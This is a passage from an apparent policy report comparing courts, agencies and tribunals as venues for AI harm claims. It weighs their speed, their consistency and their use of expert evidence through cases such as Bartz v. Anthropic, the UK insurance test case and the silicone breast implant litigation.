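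The argument also applies more strongly to some of the three open questions about AI harm than to others. If Ruth Dolan wins, the developer pays her and improves its answers about medicines, and the industry carries on, so a judge can find for her without fearing for the economy. A judge asked to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already use does have reason to fear for it. Anyone who wants a court to block a model therefore has a strong reason to ask before its release, when the evidence of danger is usually weakest.

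### More cases for the same judges

American courts may also be getting busier, partly because of AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from the 2005 fiscal year onwards, leaving out claims by prisoners. People without lawyers brought about 11 per cent of cases for two decades, then 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came mainly in areas where complaints follow a familiar pattern, such as consumer credit, foreclosure and civil rights. There was almost no increase in patent or securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

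Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. In tests, it wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before capable chatbots existed. They caution that none of this proves that chatbots caused the increase, because everyone got access at the same time, which leaves no comparison group. The long stability before 2022 makes other explanations less likely.

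Suppose that lawyers file 89 cases a year in a court and people without lawyers file 11. If lawyers keep filing 89, people without lawyers must file 18 for their share to reach 16.8 per cent, which brings the total from 100 cases to 107. If the court could only just keep up before, it falls seven cases further behind each year, and after five years it has a backlog of 35 cases, or about four months' work. The share could also have risen because lawyers filed fewer cases, and then the backlog would be smaller.

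The number of cases understates the courts' workload. By the second quarter of 2025, cases without lawyers were producing 158 per cent more docket entries in their first 180 days than before capable chatbots arrived. These cases were not ending any sooner, and someone at the court has to deal with each motion or response. Only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few for decades.

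Those extra cases can slow down a case about harm by AI even if they don't involve such harm themselves. A judge with a novel question about chatbots has more foreclosure motions to decide and no more time to do it. Most of the families suing OpenAI are in state courts, where Shah and Levy expect a larger effect because filing is cheaper and the rules are simpler. This supports the claim that a specialist tribunal would keep AI cases out of the general queue, though a tribunal that Dolan could use without a lawyer would attract more claims. Courts may save time by using AI themselves, but the study did not measure this.

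### How courts have gone faster

A court can act in weeks when it has to, by granting a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the case ends. In a US federal court, the plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and the judge weighs the effect on the defendant and the public. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Anthropic quickly got such an order in 2026 after the Department of Defense labelled it a supply chain risk. A preliminary injunction is the fair comparison for the DMV's order against Cruise, but someone still has to sue and bring the evidence, whereas the DMV could demand the video.

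A preliminary injunction is provisional and binds only the parties, but the loser can appeal immediately, and the appellate ruling can set a precedent. The Napster case produced a published appellate ruling 14 months after the record companies sued, because the appeal concerned an injunction. Garcia had asked mainly for compensation, so when her case survived the motion to dismiss after seven months, the defendants had no automatic right to appeal the product question.

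English judges produced a binding rule for a whole industry in even less time. When the government closed businesses in March 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, thousands of pubs, shops and restaurants claimed on their business interruption insurance. Many insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies did not cover a pandemic. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, brought a test case against eight of them over 21 sample policy wordings, instead of leaving each business to sue. It thought the result could affect about 370,000 policyholders.

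The FCA started the case on 9 June 2020. The two sides agreed the main facts in advance, so the court did not have to hear from hundreds of café owners. Two judges heard the arguments over eight days in July and gave judgment on 15 September. The appeal skipped the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court ruled largely for the policyholders on 15 January 2021. The case had taken seven months, or about ten from the first closures.

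An American state could try something similar to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Its attorney general and a few developers could agree on how a typical chatbot works, put the question to a trial judge, and ask the state's highest court to take the appeal directly, which many states allow for urgent questions. The method suits questions about what legal words mean. It would do little to resolve a dispute over what caused Dolan's bleeding. In England, too, businesses and insurers kept litigating for years over how much each policy should pay.

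Getting developers to take part is harder. The insurers had reason to hurry because the FCA regulated them and hundreds of thousands of customers were asking the same question. A developer that benefits from the uncertainty, as Wilf-Townsend thinks many do, has no such reason. A court could still speed up an ordinary case by setting an early trial date and deciding the legal question before the parties exchange millions of documents.

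### The times side by side

The table includes times from earlier venues, such as the vaccine programme. It also includes domain-name panels, which decide who may keep a disputed web address, because they are among the fastest private tribunals.

| Kind of decision | Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | California and Waymo | First November incident, 2026 | Freeway ban | 6 days |
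| Emergency order | California and Cruise | Crash, October 2023 | Suspension | 22 days |
| First decision | Guangzhou Internet Court, Ultraman | Filing | Judgment, February 2024 | 34 days |
| First decision | Domain-name panels | Complaint | Panel's decision | Usually about 2 months |
| First decision | *Garcia* | Suit, October 2024 | Ruling on motion to dismiss, May 2025 | 7 months |
| First decision | Vaccine programme | Petition | End of claim | 2 to 3 years on average |
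| First decision | Tesla's Autopilot recall | Federal investigation opens, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 2 years 4 months |
| First decision | New York Times and OpenAI | Suit, December 2023 | Still undecided in May 2026 | Over 2 years 4 months |
| First decision | Benavides and Tesla | Crash, April 2019 | Verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| Binding rule | FCC on AI voices | Fake Biden call, January 2024 | Declaratory ruling, February 2024 | 18 days |
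| Binding rule | English insurance test case | Claim, June 2020 | Supreme Court ruling, January 2021 | 7 months |
| Binding rule | Napster | Suit, December 1999 | Appeal ruling, February 2001 | 14 months |
| Binding rule | California's driverless-car rules | First draft, August 2024 | Adoption, April 2026 | 20 months |
| Binding rule | Betamax | Suit, November 1976 | Supreme Court ruling, January 1984 | 7 years 2 months |
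| Binding rule | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of work on the standard | Final standard | Over 7 years on average |
| Binding rule | *Google v. Oracle* | Suit, August 2010 | Supreme Court ruling, April 2021 | 10 years 8 months |

Most rows describe a single case, and people remember cases that were unusually fast or slow. Only the vaccine and OSHA figures are averages over many decisions. The starting points also differ, and several rows count from a lawsuit or a draft rather than from the first harm, so those true lags were longer.

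Even so, the venue explains only part of the difference in speed. Agencies are clearly faster at issuing emergency orders, as long as there is already a permit they can suspend. For binding rules, both agencies and courts have been fast in some cases and slow in others. The FCC and the English judges were quick because they had to interpret existing words and few facts were in dispute. OSHA took longer because it had to develop a new safety standard from scientific evidence, and *Google v. Oracle* did because it went back and forth between trial and appeal courts. Deciding whether a chatbot is a product resembles the quick cases, while deciding how a developer should test an AI agent before release resembles the slow ones and would probably take years in any of the three venues.

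### Lag measured in AI progress

A delay of 20 months means little for AI unless one knows how far the technology moves in that time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. In September 2026 Epoch put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. A lag therefore converts to

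points = 14 × lag in years.

California took 20 months to write its rules for driverless cars. At 14 points a year, AI models would gain about 23 points in that time, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If an agency took as long to write a rule for chatbots, the rule would apply to models much more capable than those its staff had studied when they wrote the first draft. Models would gain about 8 points during a test case at the English pace of 7 months, and less than 1 point before an order as quick as the one against Cruise.

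For a case as long as Betamax, the formula gives about 100 points, but this is not a reliable forecast. It assumes that a two-year-old trend will continue in a straight line for seven more years, and models released in November 2026 were already above that line. The index also measures how the best models perform on tests, and Dolan may have been using an older, cheaper one. A court cannot tell from a higher score whether chatbots have become more or less dangerous, and a better model might well have warned Dolan about the ibuprofen.

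Even if models improve by a steady 14 points a year, legal answers go out of date at different rates. If a court decides that a chatbot is a product, that answer will probably still fit a model that scores 50 points higher. A rule that lists the tests a developer must run could be out of date after a 10-point gain, because a more capable model may pass all of them and still do something dangerous that none of them covers.

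## Whether like cases get like answers

An answer that still fits next year's chatbots is of limited use if the next judge can reject it. Suppose Ruth Dolan won her case but a second patient with the same injury loses. Two judges in the same courthouse may have read the law differently, the patients may live in different states, or the court may have changed its mind between the two cases.

An appeal court can settle a disagreement between the judges below it, but usually only Congress could give California and Texas the same injury law. It may be good for a court to change its answer, because otherwise it could never correct a mistake. Different results can also be consistent. The Hangzhou developer won and Air Canada lost mainly because the facts differed.

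Even when most judges agree, the result of a case can depend on which judge hears it. If a share *p* of judges would find for Dolan, and two identical cases go to judges picked at random, the chance that the results differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50 per cent when the judges are evenly split and 18 per cent when nine in ten agree.

### One liability rule over 35 years

Real cases are never identical, which makes inconsistency hard to measure. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, reduced the problem by following one rule in one industry, the economic loss rule in construction disputes. They collected all the American state appellate decisions on it that they could find from 1970 to 2005, 461 in total. If the common law improves itself, as some economists think, judges should gradually have agreed on the rule.

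Under the economic loss rule, people whose only loss is financial generally cannot sue for negligence and have to rely on a contract. If a builder fits a roof badly, the owner cannot sue in negligence for the cost of a new one, but can sue for a piano ruined by rain that leaks through. The same rule might stop a shop from suing the developer of an AI agent that priced its stock too low.

Niblett and colleagues recorded whether each court applied the rule or made an exception, and which exception it made. They counted an exception as generally recognised if the vast majority of states accept it, as with the exception for fraud, and as idiosyncratic otherwise. For every idiosyncratic decision, they could cite a case with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule.

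| What the court did | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the rule | 290 | 63% |
| Made a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Made an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Colorado's courts let homeowners sue careless builders for purely financial loss, while Utah's do not. An Illinois appeals court allowed home buyers to sue an architect in 1984, although the state's courts usually barred such claims. Florida's Supreme Court allowed a claim of this kind in 1999 after the state's lower courts had refused others.

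For the first 25 years, judges seemed to be reaching agreement. By the mid-1990s, idiosyncratic exceptions had fallen to about a tenth of decisions. They then became more common again, though no change in the economics of construction explained the increase. Niblett and colleagues acknowledge that ten years earlier they would have reported that the law had settled. Any apparent trend in the first three years of chatbot cases probably warrants at least as much caution.

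States differed widely, with courts making some kind of exception in 16 per cent of cases in New York and 53 per cent in California. Niblett and colleagues found that region, economic growth, the judges' politics and the way states choose judges did not explain such gaps. Sympathy for weaker parties may explain a little of the variation between cases. Courts made an idiosyncratic exception in 18 per cent of cases where a weak party, such as a homeowner, sued a strong one, such as a manufacturer, and in 7 per cent of cases between two strong parties. But the rate was also 18 per cent in the few cases where a strong party sued a weak one.

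Experience mattered more clearly. States with more of these cases made fewer idiosyncratic exceptions, and a state's first ten decisions were more likely to contain one than its later decisions. This gives some support to sending AI cases to a tribunal that would see many of them, but the support is limited because about three quarters of the idiosyncratic exceptions after 1997 came from states that had heard at least ten cases.

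Cases that looked alike in the study may have differed in ways the written opinions did not mention. However, judges dissented in 19 per cent of cases with idiosyncratic exceptions and 9 per cent of those with recognised ones, which suggests real disagreement. The search also missed early cases in which the judge never named the rule. Construction changed little over the period, so the study cannot show how judges cope with a technology that changes between appeals.

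The courts applied the rule with its generally recognised exceptions in about 88 per cent of cases, and the law in a single state could be settled even when the law across the country was not. But if each judge had an 88 per cent chance of giving the usual answer, judges would still decide two identical cases differently about 21 per cent of the time.

### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed in AI copyright cases they decided two days apart. William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025, and Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June. In each case, authors had sued a developer for training language models on their books without permission, and the developer claimed fair use.

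A judge deciding on fair use weighs four factors, and two mattered most here. One is the purpose of the copying, which favours the defendant if the use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new instead of replacing the original. The other is the effect on the market for the original. Both judges found that training a language model is highly transformative, and both refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training as lost sales.

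| Question | Alsup in *Bartz* | Chhabria in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer download pirated books if it wants them for training? | It needs a separate justification, and keeping them in a permanent library is not fair use | The download shares the purpose of the training, so it was fair use here |
| Does it count against the developer if its model helps people write competing books? | No | Yes, and it will often decide the case |
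| Who won? | Anthropic on training, the authors on the pirated library | Meta, because the authors had no adequate evidence of market harm |

Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competing books to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but said the authors in his case had made the wrong arguments. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that because Chhabria found the use so transformative, the authors needed to win decisively on market harm.

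A developer that lost before one judge might have won before the other. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks AI copyright cases. Anthropic would have had much less reason to pay if Chhabria's view of pirated downloads had applied. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* drew the same conclusion and sought more evidence of how Meta had obtained and shared pirated files. Neither ruling binds any other judge, even in the same district.

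A third judge there, Eumi Lee, has a similar case about song lyrics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that she held a hearing on fair use on 21 October 2026 without ruling.

### What the appeal courts have said

The first American appeal ruling on AI training came from the other side of the country. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to train a rival search engine. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury. He revised that opinion in February 2025, writing that "Wisdom does not always find me" (quoted in the ABA Journal), and held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and had no fair use defence.

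On 29 September 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia upheld his decision. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's product did not generate new content, unlike the systems in most of the pending suits. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Their ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California, where many large developers are based.

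Groups on both sides still expect the Third Circuit's ruling to matter. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for an organisation of copyright owners. Authors Alliance (2026), a group that favours wider access to knowledge, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the judges got the law wrong. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026) wrote in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that its wider influence would depend on the issue of market harm. Alsup and Chhabria disagree most sharply on that same issue.

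The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, could settle their disagreement but appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The *Bartz* settlement removed one opportunity, and the court instead received an appeal over lawyers' fees (Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*). In September 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers whose code was on GitHub, because they had not given proper notice that they wanted to argue about what went into the AI (Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). The *Kadrey* plaintiffs have asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the conflicting rulings (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

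An appeal court can make the trial judges under it rule consistently, but only after a case that raises the question reaches it. Congress addressed inconsistency in patent law by sending nearly all patent appeals to one court, the Federal Circuit.

### Asylum decisions

Agency staff may also decide like cases differently, even though they share an employer, a manual and a building. The best-known evidence is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), in which Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied American asylum decisions. Asylum officers decide some applications after an interview. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department rather than the courts, decide others after a hearing. The researchers obtained about 133,000 decisions by 884 officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges.

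"Refugee Roulette", a study of US asylum decisions, compared officials in the same office who had each decided many applications from the same country. Offices generally assigned cases at random, so each official should have received a similar mix of strong and weak claims. In Miami, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 per cent. In one regional asylum office, some officers accepted no Chinese applicants while others accepted up to 68 per cent.

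Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of courts in different states. It still cannot show which decisions were right, and asylum is an extreme case because so much depends on whether the official believes the applicant. An agency deciding complaints about chatbots would usually have the chat log, but it would have to make a similar personal judgement if it had to decide whether a user had reasonably relied on an answer.

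Agencies can also replace judgement with a rule. In 1978 the Social Security Administration published a grid for disability claims, partly because different officials were reaching different conclusions about whether similar claimants could find work. The grid sets the outcome for each combination of age, education, work experience and physical ability. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. An AI agency could write a similar rule for drug advice, listing the questions a chatbot must ask before giving any, although the grid's critics would object that fixed rules don't suit people with unusual circumstances.

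### Domain-name panels

Specialist panels have decided tens of thousands of disputes over web addresses without binding precedent. The system began in 1999, when ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, adopted a uniform policy for cases where someone registers another person's trademark as a domain name. Everyone who registers a .com address agrees to the policy in advance, so a trademark owner can start a case even if the registrant objects.

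The trademark owner has to prove that:

- the address is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark;
- the registrant has no right to it or legitimate interest in it; and
- the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith.

One or three panellists decide each case from written arguments, usually about two months after the complaint. They can cancel the address or transfer it to the trademark owner, but they cannot award money. Neither side can appeal internally, but either can go to an ordinary court.

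The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, runs the best-known panel service for disputes over web addresses and receives more than 6,000 cases a year. Since 2005 it has published an overview of how panels answer recurring questions. Panellists often cite the overview but do not have to follow it. It records disagreements as well as majority views. For years, for example, it set out two views on whether a critic of a company may use the company's exact name as a web address. Panels in purely American disputes were more likely to side with the critic. The latest full edition leans against the critic but still mentions the American exception.

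Similar answers can still be unfair. In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that trademark owners won about 82 per cent of domain-name cases at WIPO and 83 per cent at its main rival, but only 63 per cent at a smaller provider called eResolution. The trademark owner chooses the provider, and eResolution soon went out of business. Some of the gap may reflect differences in the cases, but a provider whose income depends on trademark owners has a reason to please them.

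An AI tribunal could publish its own overview once it had decided enough cases, but the narrow test would be harder to copy. Panels can agree quickly because most cases involve obvious cheats and nobody has to measure an injury. Panellists would have far more to disagree about if they had to decide whether a chatbot caused Dolan's bleeding and whether its developer tested it properly.

### Putting many claims in one case

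Courts can also avoid inconsistent answers by letting one judge hear similar cases together. In the American federal system, a panel of judges can send related suits from across the country to a single judge for all pretrial work, a process called multidistrict litigation. McKool Smith lists a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, from California and New York, that went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025.

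Each motion then gets one answer instead of a dozen. But if the judge is wrong, every claimant suffers, and other judges lose the chance to reach a better answer. The procedure covers only federal cases, so it cannot include the families' suits against OpenAI in San Francisco's state court, although California has its own version. The federal procedure also does not guarantee an early appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it could not yet hear Meta's appeal in the consolidated social media cases. Meta relied on Section 230, a statute that protects websites from some claims over what their users post. The court said that the statute can provide a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from lawsuits, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

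In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who do not opt out. The *Bartz* settlement covered a class of authors and publishers. To allow a class action for damages, a federal judge normally has to find that the questions the members share outweigh those that differ from member to member.

AI can make it easier or harder to give like cases like answers. If one program now recommends rents for fifty landlords who used to set their own, their tenants can all challenge it for the same reason. A chatbot makes it harder when it replaces a web page that every customer read with a separate conversation for each. Dolan's doctors, her dose of warfarin and the wording of her question would all differ from the next patient's. The Supreme Court rejected a huge class settlement over asbestos in 1997 largely because the members' exposure and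 illnesses varied so much.

Legislators can alter this balance by changing what people must prove. If developers were liable for releasing a chatbot without testing it on common drug combinations, the main question would be the same for every user. A fixed payment to each user would also avoid thousands of arguments about causation, but developers would pay people who had come to no harm.

A class can sometimes prove harm that no individual can. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects 300 of 1,000 qualified women and would have rejected only 200 if it had treated them like men. It has wrongly rejected 100 women, but nobody can tell which. For each rejected woman, the chance that bias made the difference is

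100 / 300 = 33 per cent,

which is too low if she has to show that it is more likely than not. All 300 would lose separately, and consistently, although the tool certainly harmed 100 of them. If they sued together and the law allowed it, a court could award damages for 100 rejections and divide the money among the 300.

### Guidance that binds nobody

Judges in different states may also agree because they have read the same text. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes summaries of American law called Restatements. Most states, including Florida, followed its 1965 statement of strict product liability, which is why Judge Conway worked from it in *Garcia*. In Niblett and colleagues' data, one of the exceptions that most courts accept also comes from a Restatement.

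In 2024 the institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. It chose to write principles, which recommend what the law should be, because there were too few decided cases to restate. A judge facing the product question for the first time might welcome such a text, but states can ignore it. In 1998, for example, the institute proposed that people suing over a product's design should normally have to show that a reasonable alternative was available. Some states adopted the rule, but Florida's Supreme Court rejected it in 2015.

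In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, tries to answer new legal questions before anyone litigates them. In a November 2019 statement, it concluded that cryptocurrency can be property. A High Court judge adopted its reasoning the following month, and a New Zealand judge drew on it in 2020. In January 2026 the taskforce published a draft statement on how existing English law, such as negligence, would apply to harm caused by AI. In the draft, it takes the view that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable.

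The cryptocurrency statement shows how quickly such guidance can work, but the question it addressed was fairly abstract, and most of the lawyers involved agreed on the answer. Although a text can give judges in ten courts the same rule, that a developer must take reasonable care, it is less likely to make them agree on how much testing that rule required in Dolan's case.

### Disagreement as an experiment

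Some lawyers would not want judges to agree too soon. In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state may "serve as a laboratory" and try an idea without risk to the rest of the country. The Supreme Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree before it takes a case, so it can compare their reasons. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* support this view, because if Alsup's ruling had bound Chhabria, the Ninth Circuit would have had no judicial answer to the comparison with schoolchildren.

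Disagreement teaches people something only if they can see the reasons and compare the results. Asylum officers do not publish reasoned decisions for their colleagues to learn from, so inconsistency hurts their applicants and nobody gains much from it. Published judgments are better, but they do not always contain new ideas. Niblett and colleagues found that the late rise in idiosyncratic exceptions came from courts adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected.

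States' experiments with chatbot rules would also be hard to keep separate. Homeowners are covered by the rule of the state they live in, but an AI developer usually offers the same model in both Colorado and Utah. If Colorado's courts held that a chatbot is a product and Utah's held that it is a service, the developer might make the model safer everywhere, which would reduce injuries in Utah too. Or it might withdraw from Colorado, as Bluesky did from Mississippi. In either case, comparing the number of patients with injuries like Dolan's in the two states would not show which rule was better.

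## Who understands the technology

Choosing the better rule also takes some knowledge of chatbots and the people who use them. Ruth Dolan's case needs someone, such as a software engineer, who can explain how the system works and whether the developer could have caught the mistake by testing common pairs of drugs. It also needs a doctor to judge whether the ibuprofen caused her bleeding, because warfarin can cause bleeding by itself. Neither is likely to know how a general rule would affect the industry and its users. For example, if every chatbot had to send questions about doses to a pharmacist, some patients would ask one and others would guess the dose.

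A venue can be strong on one of these subjects and weak on the others. Courts spend most of their effort determining what caused a particular injury, and they can get help with this in several ways.

### How courts get expert help

Each side in an American case pays its own experts, so the court relies on the opposing side's questions to expose weaknesses in their testimony. Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, writes that some of these experts may say what they are paid to say or rely on questionable science, and that the judge has to understand the subject well enough to decide who may testify.

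Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges may let a jury hear an expert only if the testimony rests on reliable methods and fits the question in dispute. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it and how often the method goes wrong. States have their own versions of the test. If a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert on causation, the plaintiff usually loses.

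A judge can also get neutral help from a court-appointed expert or a technical adviser. Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, both sides can question the expert as a witness. The adviser helps the judge understand the evidence and normally does not testify. Judges seldom use either, but they tried both in the lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

### Silicone breast implants

Breast implants went on sale in the United States in the 1960s, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had any power over medical devices. Congress gave it that power in 1976, but devices already on the market could stay there until the FDA asked for proof of their safety. For breast implants, that proof was due in July 1991.

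By then juries had begun to rule. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million against Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, after finding that her implants had caused an autoimmune disease. Schleiter (2010), in *Silicone Breast Implant Litigation*, notes that her lawyers produced company documents suggesting that Dow Corning knew the implants often ruptured and leaked. The documents were good evidence of how the product behaved, but the link to autoimmune disease rested on a theory her experts put forward. A court order then sealed the evidence.

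Larger awards followed. Mariann Hopkins won $7.3 million in December 1991. A year later, a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million, although witnesses and lawyers in the case accepted that her symptoms amounted to "a bad flu", according to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*. None of these juries had seen a study comparing rates of connective tissue disease, the group of illnesses at issue, in women with and without implants, because the first one came out in 1994.

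The jurors did hear from many doctors. Schleiter describes one who examined more than 4,700 women with implants, over 90 per cent of them sent by lawyers, and concluded that the implants had harmed 93 per cent of the women. Schleiter blames the verdicts on publicity and aggressive lawyers, but leaves out the manufacturers' share of the blame. They had sold implants for almost 30 years without paying for the research that could have cleared them.

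The FDA did not know much more than the juries. In November 1991 its advisers found the manufacturers' safety data inadequate. The next month Hopkins's lawyer gave the agency internal Dow Corning documents from the lawsuit, which it had never seen despite having had authority over implants for 15 years. In April 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, restricted the implants to women who were having breast reconstruction and took part in a study. His advisers had just concluded that nobody had established a causal link with autoimmune disease, but he could still act because the law required manufacturers to prove safety. The Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999) records that he cited the absence of data.

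That was a reasonable decision about what companies could sell, but Kessler may have misjudged its effects. An editor at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published his explanation, told Frontline that she had expected much wider consequences than he seemed to. Dow Corning faced 137 individual lawsuits at the end of 1991 and 3,558 a year later. The Hopkins verdict and the release of company memos also encouraged people to sue. Still, people could easily have mistaken a ruling that safety was unproven for a ruling that the implants were dangerous.

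In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a settlement of about $4.25 billion. It offered fixed sums for listed medical conditions, and women did not have to prove that the implants had caused them. That June, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published the first comparative study of connective tissue disease. They found it in 5 of 749 women with implants and 10 of 1,498 without. The rates were the same, but the numbers were too small to rule out a doubled risk.

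The study was therefore public when Judge Sam Pointer, who managed the federal cases, gave the settlement final approval in September. But the companies were paying to avoid more jury trials, which they had reason to do even if the science supported them. About 440,000 women registered, far more than the fund could pay in full, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995.

The study did not help Dow Corning against Hopkins either. An appeals court upheld her award in August 1994, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. Appeals judges normally consider only the evidence the jury had.

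### Two panels of neutral scientists

By the end of 1995, more than 20 studies had failed to support a link between breast implants and autoimmune illness. In 1996, two federal judges appointed neutral scientists. Robert Jones in Oregon appointed technical advisers to help him decide which experts could testify. The other judge, Pointer, appointed a national panel under Rule 706, after rejecting the idea in 1994 partly because the science was changing so fast. Trial courts across the country could show juries video of the panel members' testimony. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compared the two judges' approaches.

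| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time taken | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost of the experts | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
| Cost of lawyers to represent the experts | None reported | About $1.16 million |

Per case, the Oregon advisers cost about $1,100 and the national panel about $78, including the lawyers.

In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1996), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, three of Judge Jones's four advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used sound methods. Jones excluded the epidemiologists' evidence too, partly because the increases in risk they relied on were too small to prove the legal claim.

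Suppose that 10 in 10,000 women without implants get a disease, compared with 16 in 10,000 women with them. If the implants explain the difference, they account for 6 of those 16 cases. The chance that they caused any one woman's disease is then

6 / 16 = 37.5 per cent.

That is too low, for the same reason it was too low for the women the hiring tool rejected, so she would lose unless she had other evidence about her own case. The statistics alone would be enough only if the risk had more than doubled.

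The national panel reported in November 1998 that it found no association between implants and connective tissue disease. The Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked for a broader review, agreed in June 1999 after examining 17 epidemiological reports. It also found that local problems such as rupture, infection and painful hardening were common enough to be the main safety concern. Pointer's panel had not examined these problems because he had asked only about the diseases in the lawsuits.

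The courts had taken more than 14 years from Stern's verdict to get a reliable answer, and even then jurors did not always hear it. In January 1999 a jury in Washington awarded a woman $10 million after the judge kept the panel's findings out of the trial. The judge later overturned the verdict because it had no reliable scientific basis. Hooper and colleagues found that the panel mattered more in settlement talks, where claims about diseases such as lupus lost most of their value. Editors were still working on the panel's video in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled.

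The scientists' answer did not settle every question about the implants' safety. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006, but the agency's *Breast Implants* now includes information on a lymphoma associated with them. The agency considers the risk low but the cancer serious, according to MedTech Dive. This does not contradict the panel's findings on connective tissue disease, but it does mean that a neutral expert's report should carry a date and list the questions it answers.

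Dolan's case would be easier, because doctors have studied warfarin for decades. The suits that blame chatbots for suicides look more like the early implant cases, with grieving families and damaging company records but little research comparing chatbot users with similar non-users. A jury could correctly find that a developer ignored warnings and still misjudge what caused a death.

### Specialist judges and patents

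Specialist tribunals still have to weigh hired experts, as the vaccine programme's special masters had to in the autism test cases. American patent law is a better example of what specialist judges add, because it has both a specialist appeals court and a tribunal of technically trained judges.

Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982 by merging two older specialist courts (Dreyfuss, *Specialized Adjudication*, 1990). Regional appeals courts had differed widely in how readily they upheld patents, and litigants had raced to file in the friendlier ones. The new court ended that disagreement.

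The results of patent cases were still hard to predict. Many depend on claim construction, in which the trial judge decides what the words of the patent cover. The Federal Circuit reviewed those decisions afresh and often disagreed, so a company could spend years on a trial and then learn on appeal that the judge had misread the patent. *Informal Deference* (Anderson and Menell, 2013) reports that the court's reversal rate on claim construction peaked above 40 per cent.

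One possible explanation is that generalist trial judges did not understand the technology. Anderson and Menell's earlier *From de novo Review to Informal Deference* (2012) suggests another. They coded every Federal Circuit decision from 2000 to 2011 and found that reversals fell sharply after a 2005 ruling, *Phillips v. AWH Corp.*, and stayed lower. They concluded that the appeal judges had most plausibly begun to defer more to the trial judges. Trial judges across the country are unlikely to have suddenly become better at understanding technology in 2005, so the earlier reversal rate must partly have reflected how willing the specialist appeal judges were to substitute their own reading.

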